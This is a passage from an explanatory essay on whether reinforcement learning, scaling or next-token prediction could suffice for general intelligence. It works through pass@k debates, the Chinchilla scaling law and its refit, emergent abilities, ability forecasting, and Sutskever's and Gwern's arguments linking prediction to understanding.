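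A small model trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues take this to show that learning from a stronger model, unlike training on reward, gave the small model reasoning it did not have before. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained on reward, so some of what the small model learned may have come indirectly from reward.

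### Replies, and the results of 2026

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) takes the opposite view, that reward training is "not merely reranking, but rather a genuine enhancement". Yue's team had tested models released by this project, so the two groups disagree partly about what counts as an enhancement.

The choice of measure matters because, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns, many attempts can produce accidental successes when there are few possible answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right answer to any given problem. The paper treats pass@k as only one measure of what a model can solve.

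Reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. If a task needs 40 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete it about once in a trillion attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about two times in three. The first model could already do each step, but nobody would say that it could do the task. If this is right, the clearest gains from reward should appear in long tasks rather than in single mathematics problems.

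The experiments of 2026 fit that expectation, though not decisively. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems from GSM8K that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved all 29 without reward training. The researchers conclude that short training mostly teaches a model to format its answers properly, while longer training modestly improves its reasoning.

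For agents that use tools over several rounds, the results are more favourable to reward. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models up to 64 attempts at each problem and up to five rounds of interaction per attempt. On the questions where this design mattered most, the trained agent solved 81% and the base agent 77%. Across these and a group of comparison questions, the trained agent solved ten problems that the base agent didn't, and failed two that the base agent solved. If training had made no difference and each of these twelve problems had been equally likely to favour either agent, a split at least this favourable to the trained agent would occur about 2% of the time. This is some evidence that training added new abilities, though small ones. Both agents solved 84 of the mathematics problems, but the training had included no mathematics, so this result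 shows only that the training didn't carry over.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger gain for an agent that searches for information. After three rounds of training, the agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. The paper concludes that training gave the agent abilities the base model lacked. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show that, because the base models in Yue's experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models.

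Problems that a model never solves remain the hardest case, because every attempt earns the same reward, which gives the model nothing to learn from. One remedy is a curriculum, which starts with easier problems and works up, though somebody has to decide which problems come first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model could do. If so, the limit that Yue's team found comes from particular training methods and not from reward in general. The team allowed for this, and suggested that longer training or more interaction with an environment might remove the limit.

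### Why pretraining spoils the experiment

Even if reward adds abilities to language models, that wouldn't show that reward is enough. R1-Zero started from a model with 671 billion parameters that had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* says that this material included a lot of mathematics and code, which allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for reward to select from. The material also included answers from OpenAI's models that other people had posted online.

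That last detail raises the possibility that R1-Zero merely recovered reasoning it had copied from another AI, but reward can produce gains without such material. DeepSeek also used reward to train a small mathematical model that predated OpenAI's first reasoning model, and its accuracy on the AIME reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for a version tuned to follow instructions. However, that model too had learned from a great deal of human mathematics.

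The same reward had very different effects depending on the model being trained, so reward alone can't explain the results. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on the AIME, while much larger ones improved a lot. The success of the small mathematical model suggests that the right pretraining can partly make up for small size.

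Without pretraining, R1-Zero would probably have produced no correct answers to reward. An untrained network outputs tokens almost at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10^50, and R1-Zero's whole training run produced only about 5 million answers. Without the reward, the model would have stayed at 15.6% on the AIME. Either pretraining or reward can therefore look responsible for the whole gain. R1-Zero is good evidence that combining the two works. It also supports the short-supply reading, that in 2025 reward was a useful thing to add to models that had already learned a lot, but it isn't evidence of what reward would do alone.

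### A test without human data

A clean test would give an agent a reward and a rich environment but no human text, recordings or demonstrations, and no network that had already trained on them. AlphaZero passed a narrow version of this test. Ineffable Intelligence, a company founded by David Silver, is a bet on agents that learn from their own experience. A general version might read as follows:

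*A reinforcement learning method published by the end of 2026, given a simulated world, a body, one simple reward and no human data, produces an agent that passes the test below by the end of 2030, using at most $5 billion of computation.*

To test the agent, an outside panel could invent twenty new tasks in the simulated world after training ends. Some would require making tools, others exploring or cooperating with strangers. The agent would pass if it learned at least fifteen of them as quickly as people who had spent a month getting used to that world. A conversation in English wouldn't work as a test, because an agent that has never encountered English can't know it. The reward during training would have to be something like collecting pebbles, chosen before anyone knew the tasks. Otherwise, the designers could reward each ability separately.

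People would still provide the world, the body and the learning method, and the result would depend on all three. The test would be fairer if the researchers published every change they made to the world during training, because a designer who keeps adding helpful obstacles is acting as a teacher. They should also train a second agent in the same world with the same budget, but only to predict what it will observe. If that agent then learned the twenty tasks just as quickly, the first agent's success would not be a reason to credit reward.

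A failure would refute this version of the claim, but not the in-principle reading or the hypothesis that intelligence serves to maximise reward. If the agent's scores were still rising steadily with more computation, a supporter could reasonably propose a larger budget. If they had stopped rising at a tenth of the budget, spending more on the same method would be hard to justify, and the supporter would need to say what was missing. If an agent first trained on human text passed the same test on the same budget, the human data would most likely have supplied something that the first agent could not learn from reward within that budget.

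## Is scale all you need, and what would show that it is not?

Supporters of reward also rely on scale when they ask for a bigger budget because an agent's scores are still rising. Scale is the best measured of the three factors. Researchers have recorded, over many training runs, how a model's loss falls as the model, its data and its computation grow. It is less clear how those measurements relate to general intelligence.

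### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit a lot of computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers whose projects last a few years tend to treat the supply as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know about the problem. This helps for a while, but then progress stalls, and somebody with a simpler method and a much faster computer does better.

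The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's lesson compares two ways of doing research, which is a more modest claim than saying that computation is enough. Computation needs a method that can use it, and he names search and learning as the two that seem to improve without limit. Some human knowledge remains in his examples. He says that modern vision systems still use convolution, a network design that looks for the same pattern in every part of an image. People chose it because they knew that a cat is still a cat when it appears in a different part of the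 picture. The lesson passes the substitution test, because the history he describes contradicts the version that replaces "computation" with "human knowledge". A field in which hand-built knowledge kept its lead for decades would count against the original version.

Gwern went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as the largest version of its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Yet given a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams. Gwern hypothesises that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and that more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Gwern contrasts this with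 the view then common at DeepMind, that researchers would have to find the right algorithms one at a time and scale each of them.

The hypothesis was a bold claim about the general direction of progress, but it didn't specify the details. Gwern admits to having no idea what a model larger than GPT-3 would learn, and to knowing of nobody who did.

### Working through a scaling law

For loss, at least, researchers can be exact. The best-known scaling law is now a piece of history. It dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced a DeepMind model called Chinchilla. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

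L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

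Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by 4,870 is 0.083. The corresponding term for the data is 0.163. Adding both terms to the floor gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so this improvement takes about a hundred times as much computation.

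At a loss of 1.94, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. At 1.81 the figure is about 16%, and at the floor it would be about 18%. A hundredfold increase in computation raises that probability by only two percentage points, but it also removes half of the loss that further scaling could remove. How much those two points matter depends on what understanding is needed to gain them, which is the main question about prediction.

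Laboratories could use the law to decide how to divide computation between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended enlarging models much faster than data, but Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow together. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but was a quarter the size and trained on more data. This better division of computation raised the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, by over seven percentage points, to 67.5%.

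The constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| | Original constants (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

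The original law predicts that a model ten times larger, with ten times the data, would reach a loss of 1.81. According to the refit, no model of any size could reach that loss on this data. The original fitting program stopped too early, and the paper rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when the base is a hundred billion. The paper also gave a margin of error so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The refit did support the paper's main practical advice, which was to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter.

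Researchers are still revising the law. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic errors in another of the original fitting methods, one that many academic studies have adopted. *Skaling* (2026) changes the formula itself, and predicts the results of high-compute training runs from low-compute ones with an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's error.

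A deeper problem is that constants that fit the same training runs equally well can give very different predictions for larger models. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those the standard method returned. They then used these rival fits to predict models trained with 300 times as much computation as the largest run. The predicted amounts of computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

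Forecasting can still work, because a large disagreement about computation can be a small disagreement about loss. With the original Chinchilla constants, fourteen times as much computation lowers the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model by only about 4%. Before training the largest model in its Delphi series, the open research project Marin registered a prediction of its final loss. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page that accompanies one of the smaller models, the prediction was within 0.2% of the result and came from runs that used 300 times less computation. So a laboratory can often predict the loss from a given computing budget, but it should be much less confident about the budget needed to reach a given loss.

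Whether a scaling law appears can also depend on how thoroughly researchers tune their models. Before each training run, they have to choose settings such as how large an adjustment the model makes at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for a scaling law in models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no usable law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The smooth curve therefore describes the best of many attempts. But the proportion of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Good tuning mattered less as the models grew, as Gwern would have expected.

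### A claim about loss and a claim about abilities

Marin's prediction could have failed, and any scaling law would be wrong if loss stopped falling as computation grew. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that the claim about loss is falsifiable, but they call it uninteresting. Nobody spends billions of dollars just to raise a probability from 14% to 16%. People care about lower loss because they expect new abilities to come with it. The claim about abilities is the important one, but it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

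The two philosophers add that we may not know how to recognise an ability when it appears. People who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists think that an IQ score measures something general. Language models developed differently from people, so their scores may not be correlated in the same way. This objection was stronger in 2024, when most of the evidence came from exams written for people. It is weaker when a model does work that is valuable in itself, such as proving an open conjecture, because the proof is valid whatever else the model can or can't do.

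Gwern's admission fits their main complaint exactly. The debate about that complaint has centred on "emergent" abilities, in a narrower sense of the word than the one Yudkowsky attacked. An ability is emergent in this sense if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted the change by extrapolating from the small models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that emergent abilities usually seem sudden because of how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to add two numbers, and its answer counts as right only if every digit is right. If each digit has the same, independent chance of being right, the chance of a correct answer is that chance raised to the power of the number of digits.

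| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a correct 5-digit answer | Chance of a correct 10-digit answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily. In the last column, the model seems unable to add for most of the rows, and then suddenly it can. On a test of 50 questions, it would probably score zero in the first row and might also score zero in the second.

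The three researchers checked this on GPT-3 and its relatives. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made new abilities "emerge" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

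Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answers in multiple-choice exams. This probability can rise gradually, but it began to rise only after the loss had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition several times, with different random starting points. Even under a continuous measure, the results formed separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, so some models had apparently found a general method that others of the same size had missed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that the test for emergence in the "mirage" paper was too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have counted as an example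 of emergence.

All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right kind. If a bank sends money to an account number with one wrong digit out of ten, the nine correct digits don't help the customer. Such jumps in usefulness are still real under Schaeffer's argument, which suggests they can be predicted by measuring accuracy on individual digits in small models and calculating when whole answers will become reliable. A supporter of scale who made such a prediction would be naming an ability and a date, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin asked.

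### Can anyone forecast an ability?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Details such as the number of answer choices could also change the pattern for a single task.

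More recent forecasts are better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple, predicts accuracy directly from computation, without predicting the loss first. Its formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the accuracy, C is the computation, and A and α are constants for each test. If α is 0.2, ten times the computation would raise accuracy from 5% to 15%, from 50% to 65%, or from 90% to 94%. The same formula can therefore produce slow progress at first, faster progress in the middle, and slow progress again near the top.

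The Apple team fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Over twelve tests, the average error was about two percentage points, and the worst was 5.6, on school mathematics. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead of using a simple formula. The network's average error over 66 tasks was also about two percentage points.

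These results answer part of the complaint. Supporters of scale can now make predictions that could easily fail, each for a named test and a stated amount of computation, and most of these have succeeded. But the results cover less than the claim about abilities does. Krajewski's team left out every run that scored within five percentage points of random guessing, so their method can't predict an ability before some sign of it appears. Marin's method can start earlier because it tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to correct answers, which improve while accuracy is still at chance. But it converts those probabilities into accuracy using a curve fitted to other models, some of which must already be good at the task. Nobody has yet used either method to predict an ability that no model had.

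### What counts as scale?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretraining. By 2026, people often used "scale" to mean two other things as well. One was reinforcement learning of the kind that produced R1-Zero, with more problems and longer training. The other was run-time computation, in which a finished model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or makes many attempts. Krajewski's team found that success on programming problems also rises predictably with the number of attempts, and that models with more training benefit most from extra attempts. But run-time computation is not included in the totals of training computation that some legislation uses to classify models.

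Patel's *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), an interview with the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest recent statement of the wider view. Amodei said he still believed what he wrote in a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that clever new techniques don't matter very much and only about seven things do. They are the amount of computation, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as training grows, and two technical matters that keep the calculations numerically stable. He regards pretraining and reinforcement learning as two such objectives. He said performance on many tasks now rises as regularly with reinforcement learning as it did with pretraining, though Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for this.

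At least two items on the list, data quality and the objective, are hard to describe as amounts. Nobody can double data quality the way they can double the number of chips, and somebody has to invent the objective. Sutskever thinks the word "scaling" narrowed what researchers tried, and in November 2025 he told Patel that he wouldn't call the recent growth of reinforcement learning scaling. If someone finds a whole new way to train models, he asked, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" He thought the answer had become ambiguous.

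The substitution test shows why the ambiguity matters. The more broadly "scale" is defined, the closer the slogan comes to "Research and resources are all you need for general intelligence". That claim would be false only if general intelligence were impossible in a machine, or needed something that neither research nor resources could supply. Even Gary Marcus, the best-known critic of scaling, could accept it, since he wants to spend research and resources on systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

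| What "scale" means | What "scale is enough" rules out |
|---|---|
| More parameters, data and computation in pretraining | A need for reinforcement learning or long reasoning at run time |
| More pretraining, reinforcement learning and run-time computation | A need for another kind of training |
| More of Amodei's seven factors | A need for important ideas outside the seven |
| More research and resources | Almost nothing |

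Leading laboratories no longer work as if the first row were true. That doesn't refute it, because pretraining alone might eventually have produced general intelligence, though with more resources. Amodei's version could still be seriously undermined if a new learning method let a small model match one trained with a thousand times the computation, or if all seven factors grew for years while abilities did not improve. He also put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. That prediction can be checked, but if it came true we still wouldn't know which of the seven factors was responsible.

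Patel objected that a system with a human ability to learn wouldn't need specially built practice environments to master a spreadsheet. He presented this as a paraphrase of Sutton, who is sceptical about language models even though their supporters often cite his essay. The objection follows from the essay, because engineers who design a separate environment for each office program are building in human knowledge again. Amodei replied that the aim is to train on a broad range of tasks. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and generalised badly, but they improved when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide range of web pages. He expects reinforcement learning to improve in the same way as it spreads from mathematics competitions to many other tasks.

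### Dividing the credit

The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give suggest a simple estimate of how much scale and new methods each contributed. Cheaper hardware and higher spending together multiply computation by 3.75 each year, and better algorithms multiply its effect by 3. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where computation accounts for about 55% of the combined growth and algorithms for 45%.

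Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made a more careful estimate from over 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. They found that better algorithms had halved the computation needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, and that the growth in computation had contributed even more to improvements in performance.

Both calculations assume that an algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The estimate by Ho's team implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient over the period. Gundlach's team removed the main improvements from small models one at a time and found a gain of less than tenfold. They estimated that the improvements they had not tested would add less than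 another factor of ten. Much of the missing gain appeared only when they compared models of different sizes, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, grew as computation increased. In total, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

The credit for this kind of improvement can't be divided between architecture and scale. A laboratory that trained only small models would have concluded that transformers were hardly worth the trouble, and one that kept the LSTM would have found scaling disappointing. The finding also counts against Gwern's remark that older designs would probably have worked too and that the transformer mostly improved efficiency. That may be true in principle, but as the efficiency gap grows, the older design becomes too expensive to train at the sizes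 where the interesting abilities appear. Amodei could reply that the transformer belongs among his seven factors because it lets computation flow smoothly through the network. But then the most important invention of the period counts as scale, and it is hard to think of an invention that wouldn't.

Companies' own explanations also make it hard to separate scale from other causes. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, but that its model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company credited more computation and organisational investment. More computation is scale by any definition, but organisational investment could mean better management, more staff or a clearer plan, none of which appears in a scaling law. The following month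 the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two accounts may concern different models, but neither shows what computation would have achieved by itself.

### The barriers that sceptics named

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus made objections that people still repeat. He wrote that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips was bound to do, rather than laws of nature like gravity. He also argued that they describe how well a model predicts words, which is different from how well it understands them. And he thought deep learning worked best where rough answers were good enough and mistakes did little harm.

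The first objection is logically correct, but the curves have not yet stopped. Marin's forecast held over a 300-fold range in 2026, and Amodei says that pretraining continues to bring gains. A related worry, which Sutskever shares, is that the supply of human text will run out. Reinforcement learning has partly eased the shortage, because a model can practise on problems without human-written solutions if a program can check its answers.

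The second objection resembles Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's point about loss, and the best reply is to look at what the models can do. In May 2022 Marcus listed five things he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or from conversations with a non-expert. Another was translating proofs from ordinary mathematical writing into a form a computer can check.

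Genewein and colleagues mention a program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks. It was about fifty times longer than Marcus specified, though he could fairly answer that an expert supervised the work and that the old program served as a perfect description of the new one. In mathematics, AI has done more than he asked for. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean has certified the result. These achievements have no bearing on a third item on Marcus's list, which was to work as a competent cook in any kitchen.

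His objection about reliability has held up best. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figure for writing the code that runs finished models was 25%, which would be too low for a human employee to keep the job. But the overall rate doubled in seven months, so these figures are poor evidence of a permanent barrier.

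The most striking change is on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The prediction that systems descended from language models would never do mathematics at this level was therefore wrong.

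For a report published in 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce general intelligence. We can't conclude that this majority was wrong, because the question was about the approaches in use at the time, and those have since changed. If general intelligence arrives after several more inventions, the 76% will have been right, even though many of them may be surprised by how soon it came. The survey is also only a record of opinion, and for much of the twentieth century a similar survey could have found a majority of experts against neural networks.

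### Holding everything but scale fixed

The same problem affects the rise on FrontierMath, which took fourteen months. At the general rate that Genewein and colleagues give, the computation available for training would have grown about fivefold in that time. In the original Chinchilla formula, five times the computation lowers the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model by less than 3%. The leading laboratories may well have increased their computation faster than the average, and a small fall in loss can sometimes produce a large jump in a score. Still, it would be surprising if pretraining on more of the same text had caused most of the rise. During those months, laboratories also improved their reinforcement learning, gave models more time to reason and prepared better training problems. The result refutes a forecast about what such systems could do, but leaves open how much of the improvement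 came from scale.

To test whether scale is enough, a laboratory would have to freeze its methods. It could take the training recipe it had at the end of 2026, including the kinds of data and the types of practice problem, and change only the quantities. Before starting, it would use small models to predict the largest model's scores on a list of named tests. Sutskever and Amodei seem to expect different results. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. If the frozen recipe met its forecasts, and the forecasts put general intelligence at an affordable size, he would be wrong. If the scores levelled off well short of general intelligence, the recipe reading would be wrong for that recipe, even if the loss had fallen as predicted.

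No company is likely to run this experiment at full size, because it would have to ignore every improvement its researchers made along the way. A smaller version is affordable, and it could address the weakness that Sutskever considers most fundamental, which is that models generalise much worse than people do. Amodei agrees that this is puzzling, since models read trillions of words and people do not, but he guesses that it won't matter. Researchers could take a series of models like Delphi, all trained by one recipe, teach each the same unfamiliar skill, and plot the number of examples it needed against its training computation. If the number were falling towards what a person needs, scale would be solving the problem. If it levelled off far above that, a hundred times more computation would not help, and building a machine that learns as quickly as a person would require something other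 than scale.

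## Is predicting well enough to be intelligent?

Most of the research on scaling laws measures how well models predict text, so the case for scale depends partly on what a model can learn by predicting. Sutskever thinks a model that predicts text well enough has to understand the world that produced the text.

### From a detective novel to an imaginary sage

In *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2022) asked Sutskever how predicting is connected with understanding. Sutskever gave the example of the last page of a detective novel, at the point where the next word is the culprit's name. A reader who has paid close attention can narrow the choice to two or three suspects. Sutskever argued that a model that can do the same must have understood something significant about the novel. He admitted that understanding is a "nebulous concept", but said that it is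 easy to measure how well a model guesses the next word, and therefore possible to improve it.

The following year, Patel suggested to him that a model trained to predict what people write could at best match people. Sutskever disagreed. He argued that predicting text well means compressing its statistics, and that to compress them, a model has to capture whatever produced them. People wrote the text, and they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so in his view the model must learn about those. A model that has learned how people's characteristics affect their behaviour can then guess what someone with far greater mental ability than the rest of us would do, even if no such person exists. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

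Sutskever did not claim that prediction alone was enough for AGI. In the same interview, he said it was quite likely that the methods of the time would not be the final form of AGI, and he expected their successor to combine several older ideas.

The first step, from prediction to compression, is almost a mathematical identity. If we calculate the loss with base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit, and a token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a loss of exactly 1 bit. A compression program can use the same model to give probable tokens short codes and improbable ones long codes, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes about 3 bits to store. The average loss is therefore the size of the compressed text per token, not counting the model itself, and predicting better makes the file smaller.

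### What the best predictor would know

The second step has some mathematics behind it too. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who predicts heads with a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits per toss. Predicting 50% costs 1 bit, and predicting 90% costs 1.10 bits. No other prediction does as well as 70%, because the average loss is the sum of two parts:

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

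Here p stands for the true probabilities and q for the predicted ones. The entropy, H(p), is the loss due to the coin's randomness. D(p‖q) is the extra loss from predicting the wrong probabilities, which is zero only when q equals p. The same formula applies to the next token after any piece of text, so a model with the lowest possible loss would assign every continuation its true probability.

A model that predicts the same probabilities as the world may not arrive at them in the same way. Any two methods that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one simulates the author's thoughts and the other uses an enormous lookup table. For simple data, a shortcut can be small as well as accurate.

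In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that looks for what produced its data. It considers every possible computer program and discards those whose output contradicts the data so far. It then combines the remaining programs' predictions, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After seeing 01010101, it gives far more weight to "repeat 01" than to a longer program that lists those eight digits and then prints something else. If a program 10,000 bits long can calculate the true probabilities, the ideal predictor's total loss is at most about 10,000 bits more than if it had used those probabilities from the start, however much data it sees, so it eventually stops making serious mistakes.

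Nobody can build this predictor, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the next digit. Solomonoff's theory supports the claim that prediction is enough in principle, but it doesn't establish what a neural network will learn from a finite amount of text. Gwern defends the argument from prediction but admits to having long found it "too much like a magic trick" for this reason. Other algorithms would also solve AI in theory, but only with a computer bigger than the universe.

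The theory gives less support to the third step. A perfect predictor gives the true probabilities of what people would write. After the words "The wisest person who ever lived was asked how to cure cancer, and replied", the most probable continuation is whatever an ordinary writer would make up. A model might represent wisdom as a quality that varies between people, and be able to increase it beyond the level of anyone in the data. But training would not directly reward it for doing this correctly, since none of the text comes from such a person.

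Sutskever's conclusion could still be right, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A novelist decides who the murderer is, while the reader has to work it out. Chemists can read the result of an experiment off an instrument and report it, but a model would have to know some chemistry to predict it. So predicting a text could require abilities that the people who wrote it didn't have. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, cite evidence that language models were already better than people at guessing the next token, though they note that this may only be because the models had stored more general knowledge.

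### One token in a thousand

"Well enough" is the difficult part of Sutskever's claim. Suppose that one token in a thousand needs hard reasoning, as the culprit's name does, and that a model predicts the other 999 as well as possible. If its loss on each hard token is one bit higher than it should be, it gives the right answer half the probability it should, such as 40% instead of 80%, but its average loss rises by only 0.001 bits per token. Even if its loss on each hard token were ten bits higher, so that it gave the right answer about a thousandth of the probability it should, the average would rise by only 0.01 bits.

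For comparison, Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is about 2.8 bits per token. By the original Chinchilla formula, a model of that size could lower its loss by 0.001 bits with about 2% more computation. No one could tell from the average alone whether a small improvement came from better reasoning or slightly better guesses about spelling and punctuation.

Gwern uses similar numbers to reach a more hopeful conclusion. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character of text. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, progress slows. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that can't tell whether to write "he" or "she" needs one extra bit over 73 characters, or about 0.014 bits per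 character. Mistakes such as forgetting that someone in a story has died add even less. People need about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argues that "the last bits are deepest" because the remaining gap between models and people consists of exactly the things we call understanding.

Gwern compares this to human life. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or walk downstairs. People differ mainly in rare decisions, and one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison, so a tiny difference in average performance can matter enormously.

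Both sides can accept that difficult abilities have little effect on the average loss, but they disagree about whether training will produce those abilities anyway. Gwern thinks it will, because shortcuts stop working when the data are varied enough. A model can memorise a few thousand sums more easily than it can learn to add, but each new sum makes the memorised list longer, while the method of addition stays the same size. Eventually addition is the simplest way to predict all the sums.

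However, a model can't learn everything easy before it learns anything hard. By the Chinchilla formula, removing 99% of the loss that scaling could still remove would take more than ten trillion times as much computation. The hard abilities therefore have to appear while the model is still making many easy mistakes. GPT-3 did learn some arithmetic long before it ran out of easier things to learn, but we can't tell from the average loss which abilities will come early.

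To find out, researchers could mark the hard tokens in a collection of new text and measure the loss on them separately, in models of different sizes. If the loss on hard tokens fell steadily along with the average, Gwern would be right for that kind of reasoning. If it stayed flat as the average improved, or differed widely between models with the same average, a low loss would not be good evidence of understanding. The existing evidence is mixed. Scores on some exams began to rise only after the loss had fallen below a certain point, which fits Gwern's account, but performance on most of the tasks Lourie's team examined did not improve predictably as the loss fell.

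### A token that needs a plan

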